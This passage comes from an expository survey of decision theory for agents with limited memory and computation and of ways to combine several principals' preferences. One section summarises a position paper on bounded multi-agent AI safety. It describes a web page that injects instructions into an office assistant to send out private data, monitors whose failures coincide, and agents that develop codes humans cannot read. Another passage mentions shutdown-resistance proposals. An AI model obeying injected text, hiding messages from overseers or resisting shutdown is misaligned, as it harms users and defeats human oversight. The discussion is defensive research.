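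The nodes could also report probabilities and postpone the yes-or-no decision. If each node in the table is certain of its answers, averaging gives a probability of 2/3 that the backup is intact, 2/3 that the data are damaged and 1/3 that both are true. These numbers are coherent because any average of coherent probabilities is coherent. The contradiction appears only when the group rounds each number to a yes or a no. An operator could instead use the 1/3 probability to weigh the harm of an unnecessary restoration against that of leaving damaged data in place.

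## Models of agents with limited memory and computation

The Bayesian agents in the pooling theorems see different things, but each works out everything its own evidence implies without using any time or storage. A real node has limited storage and time. Theorists have three main ideas about how it should behave. A satisficing agent stops at the first option that is good enough. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. In an information-cost model, an agent weighs the benefit of departing from its default behaviour against a penalty for doing so.

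### Satisficing

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that real decision makers set an aspiration level and stop searching when they find an option that meets it, rather than looking for the best option.

Suppose a repair node generates possible fixes one at a time. The quality of each fix is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each test costs 0.02. If the node accepts the first fix with a quality of at least a, it runs 1/(1 − a) tests on average, and the fix it accepts has an average quality of (1 + a)/2. Its expected payoff is

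(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a)

The node earns the most at an aspiration level of a = 0.8, where it runs five tests on average and earns 0.8. At a = 0.95, it would earn only 0.575 because it would run too many tests.

To find the level of 0.8, however, someone had to know the distribution of fixes and solve an optimisation problem. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe the resulting paradox. An agent that optimises subject to its own limits faces a harder problem than an agent without limits, and deciding how long to work on that problem is a further problem, and so on without end. They avoid this regress by assuming that the agent cannot reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer calculates how its choices depend on those resources.

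### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by giving the optimisation to the designer. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a machine M and a set of environments **E** with known probabilities. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility when M runs program l. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run

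Running a program takes time, so V already accounts for the effects of delay. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected result under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

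Russell and Subramanian contrast this with choosing the best sequence of computations separately for each decision. Choosing the sequence also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

Their main example is a mail-sorting machine that must route each letter before the next one arrives. They illustrate the calculation with three decision procedures. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds with a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds with a quality of 0.7. The machine can run several in turn, and when time runs out it acts on the result of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

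If the machine has exactly 10 seconds, it should run C, the most accurate procedure. If it has 6 seconds, it should run B. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, C is no longer the best choice, because it finishes in time in only 30% of cases and so has an expected value of 0.21. Running B alone has an expected value of 0.25, as does running A, B and C in that order.

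The definition also fits a distributed system if M includes the nodes' separate memories. An ex ante optimal team strategy is then the special case with limited information but unlimited computation. The definition does not help the designer find the best program.

A limit on one player can also change what other players do. The Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the meeting of the two self-driving cars, is an example. If two unlimited players play it for a fixed number of rounds, they defect in every round in equilibrium. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are machines with a finite number of internal states. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds.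 In the simplest case, a machine with fewer states than rounds cannot count down to the last round, where the argument for defection begins.

### Learning from a very short note

A node that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can still learn if it can read a note from the previous session. Suppose the note can take only m values. In each session, the node reads the note, makes one observation and writes a new value. All histories that lead to the same value belong to the same information set.

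Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found how well such an agent can learn which of two hypotheses is true. Its observations are independent, and it uses the same updating rule at every step, possibly with random numbers. Let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and γ is the largest possible likelihood ratio divided by the smallest. The lowest long-run probability of error is then

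P* = (2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1) / (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

provided that γᵐ⁻¹ is at least as large as the prior odds in favour of the likelier hypothesis.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.3, and both are equally likely at the start. Heads has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and tails has one of 3/7, so γ = (7/3)². Writing g for (7/3)ᵐ⁻¹ turns the formula into (g − 1)/(g² − 1), which simplifies to 1/(g + 1):

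P* = 1 / (1 + (7/3)ᵐ⁻¹)

| Values the note can take | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.0005 |

With unlimited memory, the node could count heads and its error would fall to zero as it saw more tosses, but if its memory can take only two values, it never becomes more accurate than a guess from a single toss.

An agent needs a longer note when the evidence is weaker. For example, if the coin's bias is either 0.51 or 0.49, even a note with 100 possible values leaves an error of about 0.019.

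### Why a good rule ignores most of the evidence

Suppose the note can hold "low", "middle" or "high", and the node guesses a bias of 0.7 when it reads "high" and 0.3 when it reads "low". An obvious rule moves the note up one value after heads and down one after tails. The note is then at "middle", where the node has no basis for its guess, about 27% of the time, and the overall error is 0.247.

The node can do better by mostly ignoring tosses that contradict a "high" or "low" note. Suppose it responds to such a toss by moving back to "middle" only with a small probability δ. In the long run, moves between neighbouring values must balance. If the bias is 0.7, this means that

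P(high) × 0.3δ = P(middle) × 0.7

P(low) × 0.7δ = P(middle) × 0.3

Dividing one equation by the other shows that "high" is (7/3)² times as likely as "low", whatever the value of δ. A smaller δ only reduces the time the node spends at "middle". The error is 0.167 when δ is 0.1 and 0.156 when δ is 0.01, and as δ shrinks toward zero it approaches Hellman and Cover's limit of 9/58, or about 0.155. But if δ is zero, the node keeps its first opinion forever and its error is 0.30. So no rule is optimal, although some come arbitrarily close to the limit.

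A Bayesian would also give odds of 49 to 9 after seeing two heads and no tails. For this coin, a node whose memory can take m values can at best match the odds of a Bayesian who has seen m − 1 heads in a row. Further tosses cannot raise the odds above this limit because the node has no memory left to record them.

When readings differ in reliability, the node should wait for the most reliable ones. Suppose 1% of its readings are 99% reliable, the rest are 70% reliable, and it can tell them apart. If its note can hold only two values, the node should ignore the weaker readings and record only the latest strong one. Its error is then 0.01, the minimum given by the formula.

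A small δ makes the node slow to correct a mistake, which a long-run average does not show. With δ = 0.01, a node that has wrongly written "low" takes about 143 tosses on average to change it. A larger δ is better if the node has to act soon or if the coin can change.

Random numbers reduce the memory a node needs. Without them, it would need something like a counter to ignore 99 contrary tosses out of 100. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that the saving can be arbitrarily large. For any memory size, there are problems in which every deterministic rule does little better than chance, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) adds that for any single problem, a fixed number of extra bits is enough for a deterministic rule to beat the best randomised one,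 so randomisation matters most when memory is very small.

### A price on information

Hellman and Cover limit an agent to a fixed amount of storage. Ortega and Braun instead set no limit on how much information an agent can process, but assign a cost to the processing. They start with three assumptions about the cost of narrowing the possibilities from an event B to the part of B in which A also holds.

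1. The cost depends only on the probability P(A | B).
2. Narrowing down in two steps costs the same in total as doing it in one.
3. A less probable result costs more.

Probabilities multiply over successive steps while costs add, so the cost of a step must be proportional to the logarithm of its probability, and is written −(1/β) log P(A | B). The factor 1/β is the cost per unit of information.

A decision works in a similar way. The agent has a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each action before it thinks about the case at hand. Thinking changes this to a policy p. The agent chooses p to maximise

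Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)), summed over all actions a

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from p₀.

To find the best policy, suppose the agent shifts a little probability from action b to action a. At the maximum, the gain in utility must equal the extra cost of information. This means that the quantity

U(a) − (1/β) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

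has to be the same for every action the agent might take. Rearranging gives

p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is close to 0, information is so expensive that the agent follows its default. As β grows, the agent approaches the perfectly rational one.

Now take two actions worth 1 and 0, with a default of 50% each. The probability of the better action is 1/(1 + exp(−β)).

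| β | Probability of the better action | Information cost | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.167 | 0.785 |
| Very large | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At β = 1, an agent that always chose the better action would incur an information penalty of 0.693 and be left with 0.307, less than it would get by following its default.

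The agent's choice depends on its default probabilities as well as on β. If the default probability of the better action is 0.1, the agent chooses that action with probability 0.232 at β = 1 and 0.691 at β = 3. If the default probability is zero, the agent never chooses it.

The agent does not have to solve this optimisation problem. Ortega and Braun compare it to an agent that draws several actions at random from its default policy and takes the best one. In the example, two draws find the better action with probability 0.75, close to the probability for β = 1, and β = 3 corresponds to between four and five draws. They prove that the difference between the two agents shrinks exponentially as resources grow. With ample resources, however, both choose the best action almost every time, so the theorem gives little support to the comparison when resources are scarce.

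The model also measures only one kind of resource use, the divergence from the default. With two actions and an even default, this divergence is at most log 2, however long it takes to find the right action. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with computing time and storage to future work. The model's probabilities can also depend on how one lists the options. If the worse action appears twice and the default is even over all three entries, the probability of the better action at β = 1 falls from 0.731 to 0.576. In reply to a related criticism, Ortega and Braun say that a new set of options may also change the default and the value of β.

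### Groups of limited agents

If each agent can process only a little information, a group may do better by dividing the work. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) extends the information-cost model to find the best division. Each agent may depart from its default behaviour by only a limited number of bits on average. Some agents choose final actions, while others only decide which agent handles a case. For each arrangement of agents, a numerical procedure adjusts all the policies and defaults to maximise a single expected utility.

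Adjusting the defaults leads agents to specialise. An agent that receives only one kind of case can use a default that already favours suitable actions, so it needs fewer bits to choose one.

In their call-centre example, there are 24 possible calls in three topics, each with two subcategories of four calls. The right response is worth 1, a response meant for another call in the same subcategory 0.85, one from elsewhere in the same topic 0.7, and any other response 0. Choosing the right response every time requires log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of information about the call. An agent with less information still scores at least 0.85 if it can identify the subcategory, and at least 0.7 if it can identify only the topic.

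| What the system knows about the call | Bits | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.26 |
| Topic | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| Topic and subcategory | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| Exact call | 4.6 | 1.00 |

Sorting calls by topic takes about a third of the information and yields most of the benefit. This favours having a coordinator sort the calls and specialists answer them.

Gottwald and Braun compared five ways of arranging up to ten agents for this task. When the coordinator had 1.6 bits and every other agent had 0.1, the best designs were strict hierarchies with one agent at the top, three in the middle and six specialists. Designs did considerably worse if only one agent heard the customer or if a single agent chose every response.

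When the top agent was cut to 1 bit and a second agent was given 0.5 bits, strict hierarchies were no longer the best design because the top agent could not tell the three topics apart. The best design now had two coordinators that examined each call independently and jointly selected one of eight specialists.

Fixed branches can also be a weakness. In another test, the top agent had only 0.4 bits, while the three middle agents had 2.6 bits each. A middle agent that could send calls to only two specialists could not correct the top agent's mistakes. When the middle agents could send calls to any of the six specialists, they could ignore the top agent and sort the calls themselves.

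Gottwald and Braun then tested all their designs with up to three steps and ten agents on 12 utility functions and 148 sets of limits. The design with two parallel coordinators and eight specialists had the best average result, and the strict hierarchies were nearly as good. Specialists under a coordinating level did best when the coordinators had enough capacity to sort cases reliably and the specialists could observe each case directly. When one agent had much more capacity than the rest, it sometimes did best working alone.

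These are calculations for small artificial tasks. Information flows in only one direction, and sending a message uses no resources beyond the processing inside each agent. In each test, most agents had the same capacity, which, as Gottwald and Braun acknowledge, favours designs that spread the work evenly. Their numerical procedure can also stop at a local optimum, as the search for good rules in Witsenhausen's problem can.

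### Limits as a design choice

In the models described so far, an agent's limits are given. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a June 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues that developers should impose limits deliberately. It proposes building large systems from agents with restricted memory, data access, planning budgets and permissions, and combining these agents through interfaces that people can inspect.

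Their best argument is that serious harm often requires several abilities at once, and a designer can give them to different agents. They mention an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. A malicious web page could instruct it to send the private data away. If each permission belongs to a different agent, no single agent can both receive the instruction and carry it out. Hyland and colleagues extend this to separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposals from approval. Such limits are also easier to check, because an inspector can verify which files and tools an agent can access without working out a large model's goals.

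The separation works only if the agents' messages are restricted too. Otherwise, the agent that reads the web page might pass the instruction on to the agent with the private data. Hyland and colleagues therefore want messages that people can read and trace to a sender, but they ask how to stop agents whose communication is limited from developing codes that people cannot read. Witsenhausen's problem shows how this could happen without any intention to deceive, since the best design found so far encodes a message in the correction itself.

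Redundant checks are similarly weak when their failures are correlated. Like the generals' three messengers, three monitors that each miss 10% of attacks rarely all fail together if their failures are independent. But if they are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. Hyland and colleagues warn that shared training data and tools can make failures coincide.

Limiting agents also has other drawbacks. A system of limited agents has less general capability for the same amount of computing, and coordination may use more resources than specialization saves. A single general agent may be better suited to work that depends on one continuous context or can't be divided cleanly. A narrow specialist can fail on unfamiliar cases, and an agent with little foresight may follow a disastrous policy on a long task. Some useful abilities, such as strategic planning, are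 also dangerous, so a designer cannot always remove the danger and keep the benefit. Hyland and colleagues present no experiments, and they consider explaining when many limited agents outperform one general agent with the same resources to be the most important open problem.

Another objection is that the system may again have one dominant agent, the one that coordinates the others. This agent has to divide up the task, assign the parts and check the results, which could require access to all the information and authority over every other agent. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest limiting coordinators to routing tasks, having several independent coordinators check one another, making the rules for assigning work public, and referring decisions that affect safety to humans.

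Gottwald and Braun's results partly support this reply. In the call centre, sorting by topic needs 1.6 bits while answering perfectly needs 4.6, so a coordinator can be much less capable than the system it serves. Splitting the coordination between two agents also gave the best average result in their wider comparison. But their coordinators only choose who handles a case. Dividing an unfamiliar project into parts and judging whether the finished parts fit together may require much of the knowledge that the designer wanted to keep separate.

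## Proofs about combining preferences into one agent

The coordinators and specialists in the call centre all pursue the same expected utility. Many real nodes act for different principals, the people or organisations they serve. A household robot takes orders from several family members, and office software may serve colleagues who want different things. Such a system behaves as one agent with fixed preferences only if its choices maximise the expected value of a single utility function. Whether a designer can build that function from the principals' own utilities depends mainly on whether the principals have the same beliefs.

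### Shared beliefs lead to a weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the basic result for people who agree on all probabilities. Suppose that every member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group respects the Pareto principle: if every member prefers one gamble to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, so is the group. Apart from an added constant, the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

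U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The proof assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility for a gamble can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities. This dependence must be linear, because a coin toss between two gambles averages the members' expected utilities and the group's in the same way.

For example, suppose an assistant that Ann and Ben share has one free hour. Working for either person is worth 10 to that person and nothing to the other, while a compromise task is worth 4 to each. A designer who cares about equality might set the system's utility to that of whichever of them is worse off. The compromise then scores 4. Working for either person scores 0, so a coin toss between the two also scores 0. Yet Ann and Ben both prefer the coin toss, which has an expected value of 5 to each of them. A weighted sum of their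 utilities avoids this conflict.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so a designer who uses the formula still has to decide how much each person's interests count. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, but in a sum with equal weights it makes her interests count ten times as much. Harsanyi claimed to have given utilitarianism a new foundation, but Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Amartya Sen considered the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. One reason to doubt Harsanyi's claim is that a utility function derived from choices between gambles may not measure how well off a person is.

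### Why different beliefs cause trouble

When the members also disagree about the facts, a natural procedure is to combine their probabilities into a group belief, combine their utilities into a group utility, and maximise expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, required the group belief to depend only on the members' beliefs and the group utility only on their utilities. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for everyone. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, which always copies one member's probabilities, meets all these conditions.

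Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without separating the two steps in advance. He asked when a group can have expected-utility preferences and respect the Pareto principle. If members' beliefs and utilities are varied enough that no member's probabilities or utilities are a combination of the others', weak versions of the principle make one member a dictator, and a strong version leaves no solution. A 1993 version of the paper includes an example of a group that violates this condition and avoids dictatorship.

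*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates the conflict with a fictional duel adapted from the economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Two gentlemen must decide together whether to fight, and not fighting is worth 0 to both.

| | Utility if man 1 wins | Utility if man 2 wins | Probability that man 1 wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
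| Man 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Both men want to fight, but a group with their average beliefs and average utilities does not. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious. The men agree only because each is confident he will win, and they cannot both be right. On this view, the Pareto principle carries little weight when people want the same action for contradictory reasons.

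In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore restricted the principle to choices whose consequences depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. Under this restriction, a group can have expected-utility preferences in which its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

Dietrich objects that such a group does not update by Bayes' rule. In his version of the duel, man 2 might win either because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. Both men then learn that man 2 does not have a better weapon. If they update first and then average, the group gives man 1 a 72% chance of winning and values the duel at −0.19, so it does not fight. If the group instead updates its old average, it gives him an 83% chance and values the duel at 0.08, so it fights.

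The conflict disappears if the group takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities. To do this, it raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Man 1's chance is then 80% in either order. Dietrich proves that when there are three or more possible states of the world, only this rule, together with a weighted sum of utilities, produces a group that maximises expected utility and follows Bayes' rule. His proof assumes that the group's preferences vary continuously with its members', and that the group respects unanimity when the members agree on all probabilities.

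The theorem applies only to news that reaches every member, so it does not cover a node that learns something alone. A geometric average, like an ordinary one, does not add up the nodes' separate evidence.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

A group can also keep its members' beliefs separate and evaluate each member's interests using that member's own probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what this implies for a machine that acts repeatedly for two principals, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a shorter version of the result. The result concerns Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, as each principal judges it in advance.

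After the machine has made observations o, such a policy chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that principal i assigned in advance to the observations o, given the machine's actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is the action's expected utility for principal i, based on that principal's own updated beliefs. The machine therefore gives more weight to the interests of whichever principal predicted the observations better.

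Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each. Principal 1 forecasts rain with probability 0.9 and principal 2 with probability 0.3. If it rains, principal 1's new weight is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

and principal 2's is 0.25. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. Before the weather is known, each principal expects to end up with an average weight of about 0.69, so both welcome the arrangement.

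The proof shows why the arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule. In it, an imaginary coin determines which principal is right about everything, both how the world works and what is worth pursuing, and it favours principal 1 with probability w₁. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, it is optimal for a single agent in this imaginary world. Rain is then evidence about how the coin landed. The machine is still one agent with a fixed prior and a fixed utility function, but under that utility function a weather report counts as evidence about whose wishes matter. Critch grants that mixing facts and values this way is often considered a conceptual error. If the principals have the same beliefs, observations never change the weights and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

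Critch and Russell illustrate the advantage with a robot that divides a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to its recipient, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot with fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake evenly, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it may either split the cake evenly or give it all to the person with the larger weight, but the other person still expects at most 20.

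Mongin's objection about spurious agreement applies to the two expectations of 27. If the true probability of a red cake is p, Alice gets 30p on average and Bob gets 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so at least one of them averages 15 or less. An outsider would therefore conclude, whatever probability they assigned to a red cake, that the bet makes one of them worse off than sharing. The theorem describes what principals would agree to if they trusted their own forecasts, which is a weaker recommendation than it first appears.

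Repeated observations can also shift the weights drastically. If it rains on ten independent days with the same two forecasts, the ratio of the weights grows to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. The machine then almost ignores principal 2, only because principal 2 forecast poorly. Critch and Russell note that such a contract succeeds only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after losing their bets.

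Other limits concern the bargaining. A policy that serves principal 1 and ignores principal 2 is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not guarantee that each side gets at least as much as it could without a deal. The principals must also have common knowledge of one another's beliefs. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should want to learn from it before betting against him. The principals may also have reason to misreport their beliefs. In the rain example, principal 2 could raise its expected weight from 0.688 to 0.692 by reporting a forecast of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

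Both papers assume a machine with full memory. A cake robot that forgot the colour before cutting could not give both people more than 20. In a distributed system, each node would need access to at least the current ratio of the weights. A node that did not observe the rain would keep treating the two principals equally.

### Members with vetoes

In all these results, the group can compare any two options, but a committee may be unable to. In a 2019 essay, John Wentworth argued that a system can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. He modelled such a system as a committee of subagents, each with a utility function and a veto over every change. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell reconsidered the argument using the example of two people who share a pizza.

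| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The pair swaps its current pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni. They will not swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects. They will not make either of these last two swaps in reverse.

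No utility function can represent these choices. If a refusal to swap meant indifference, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni. Mushroom would then be as good as pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni.

The pair's choices also depend on the order of the offers. If it has a cheese pizza and someone offers anchovy and then pepperoni, it ends up with anchovy, but if pepperoni is offered first, it ends up with pepperoni. Even so, nobody can lead the pair through a cycle of swaps and charge for each one, because every swap it accepts makes both members better off. Wentworth saw financial markets as systems of this kind. Past trades determine how wealth is distributed among the traders, which affects what the market as a whole will accept.

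### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell credit a critic, Nate, with persuading Wentworth that he had overlooked contracts. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone offers pepperoni. With their vetoes, they keep whatever they start with, so John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. Under a contract in which John gives up his veto over the swap to anchovy and David gives up his over the swap to pepperoni, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni. John's expected utility rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

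The exchange can fail if one side gives up more than the other. If the pair starts with anchovy three times out of four, for example, the same contract would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by randomising when they sign. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, the chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni, and each person's expected utility rises by 0.25.

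Harsanyi's weighted sum can describe both contracts. With equal weights, pepperoni scores 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3, the same order as the first contract produces. The randomised contract matches a weight of 1/3 for John and 2/3 for David, under which anchovy and pepperoni tie. Wentworth and Lorell conclude more generally that members with vetoes have an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. They give an intuitive argument for this and leave a rigorous, general version to others.

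The disagreement is partly about which pressures shape a system. Competition tends to remove systems that others can drain of resources, but one speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sees no equally strong pressure against path-dependent preferences. The other replies that a system that optimises well will avoid such preferences so as not to miss free gains. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a practical test. If a market lacks complete preferences, an outsider should be able to arrange the missing contract and collect part of the gain.

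Their argument assumes that the members can bind themselves to an agreement and remember it. Suppose John and David are separate nodes and David loses his record of the contract. John lets the pair swap mushroom for anchovy, but David then vetoes pepperoni, so the pair always ends up with anchovy. In the first example, John's expected utility falls to 1, below the 1.5 he had with no contract. A designer can prevent this by installing the contract, including the result of any random draw, in both nodes before they separate.

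The members must also expect similar offers. If their beliefs differ, they may find no probabilities that both accept, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. Critch and Russell's theorem implies that, when beliefs differ, an efficient contract will generally shift weight between the members as events unfold, so it would not give the committee a fixed ranking of pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell also point out a tension in their model, in which the members ignore future offers when they trade but plan for them when they sign the contract. This is plausible mainly when a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

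A single agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself without filling them by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. For example, if it prefers pepperoni to mushroom and swaps pepperoni for anchovy, having no preference between those two, it will then decline to swap anchovy for mushroom. But a node that starts every session without a record of earlier swaps cannot follow this rule.

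The dispute matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist being switched off. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, the safeguard may not last. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the proposal will fail unless someone finds a way around their argument.

### Private objectives for a common goal

Sometimes a designer starts with one common goal and must give each agent its own objective. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) study large systems with little or no central communication or control, in which each agent learns by trial and error to increase a private reward. They ask which private rewards will make the agents' separate learning serve the common goal.

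Rewarding each node for its own results can fail badly. Suppose ten nodes each have one job, which is worth 3 if the node runs it locally. If k jobs run on a shared server, each is worth 12 − 2k, because they slow one another down.

| Jobs on the server | Value of each server job | Total value of all ten jobs | Contribution of one server job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 | 6 |
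| 3 | 6 | 39 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 34 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | 25 | −6 |

Nodes that care only about their own jobs will keep joining until four are on the server, since 4 is more than 3. The total is then 34, although it could be 40.

A standard remedy is to pay each node the difference that it makes. If G is the common payoff, node i receives

Dᵢ = G(with node i) − G(without node i)

where the other nodes' actions are the same in both terms. The last column of the table gives this amount for a job on the server. A third job would be worth 6 in itself but would take 2 from each of the other two, so it contributes only 2. Running it locally contributes 3. The nodes therefore stop at two server jobs, which is the best number.

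Node i cannot affect the second term, so any change in its action alters Dᵢ and G by the same amount, and whatever improves its private reward also improves the common payoff. Rewarding every node with the whole of G would have this property too, but would make learning harder. If 100 nodes make independent and equally variable contributions to a total, each node's own contribution accounts for only 1% of the variation in that total, and subtracting the second term removes the other 99% from its reward.

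Aligned rewards do not remove the traps that team theory describes. In the earlier A/B problem, neither node gains by being the only one to leave A, whether it receives G or Dᵢ. The server example avoids this trap only because each additional job on the server contributes less than the one before.

Someone must also calculate what would have happened without the node. For the server, each node needs only the number of jobs and the formula for their value, so a single broadcast to all nodes is enough. In a complicated project, estimating that outcome may require the kind of detailed model that Wolpert and Tumer want to avoid. They report successes in artificial tasks such as routing data packets through a network.

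Wolpert and Tumer observe that a designer has more freedom than a government that regulates an economy. Economists need auctions and similar mechanisms to get honest reports from people, who already have their own aims, whereas a designer can avoid that need by choosing the agents' aims. The designer has less freedom when each node represents a user. The best arrangement for the server gives two jobs a value of 8 and the other eight a value of 3, so a node representing the owner of one of those eight jobs has reason to object.

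### Where one agent ends and the next begins

Conitzer treats this choice between loyalty and a common goal as part of designing an agent's boundaries. In his example, cars that pool their data but decide selfishly are one agent for collecting data and many agents for driving. Some parts might remain central and represent no particular user, and designers would also have to decide how many should.

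The theorems about beliefs support this division. If the cars start from the same prior and pool all their evidence, they hold the same probabilities. They then have no disagreement to bet on, and fixed weights are enough for any joint decision. Their separate driving objectives can still conflict, as when two cars meet on the road and both drive aggressively.

Loyalty can still produce a better overall result if it leads more people to buy the cars. Suppose impartial cars would prevent 80% of their drivers' accidents but only a quarter of drivers would buy them, while loyal cars would prevent 60% and half of drivers would buy them. If all drivers have the same accident rate, impartial cars would prevent 20% of all accidents and loyal cars would prevent 30%. Conitzer cites research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan to support his warning about adoption.

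The central parts still need a common objective. Nobody could rank every situation a car might meet, so Conitzer suggests asking a sample of the people affected how they would trade one outcome against another. Suppose each person states how many units of B are worth one unit of A (x), how many of C are worth one of B (y), and how many of C are worth one of A (z). Their answers are consistent if z = xy. Three people might answer (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1), which are all consistent. But the medians, (1, 1, 2), are inconsistent, just as majority votes can contradict each other. The geometric means, about (1.26, 1.26, 1.59), are consistent, though a single extreme answer can change them a lot.

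Sharing data also makes loyalty harder to maintain. If the pooled data shows that one owner's car always gives way, the other cars can exploit this by driving aggressively whenever they meet it. A designer who wants loyal agents may therefore pool data about roads and weather but not about each owner's habits.

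## Complexity results and numerical tests

A designer who can define the best strategy for a set of nodes still has to find it, and most systems have too many strategies to list. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Numerical tests measure how well particular programs do on particular problems.

### What a hardness proof shows

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These problems form the class P. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time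 algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

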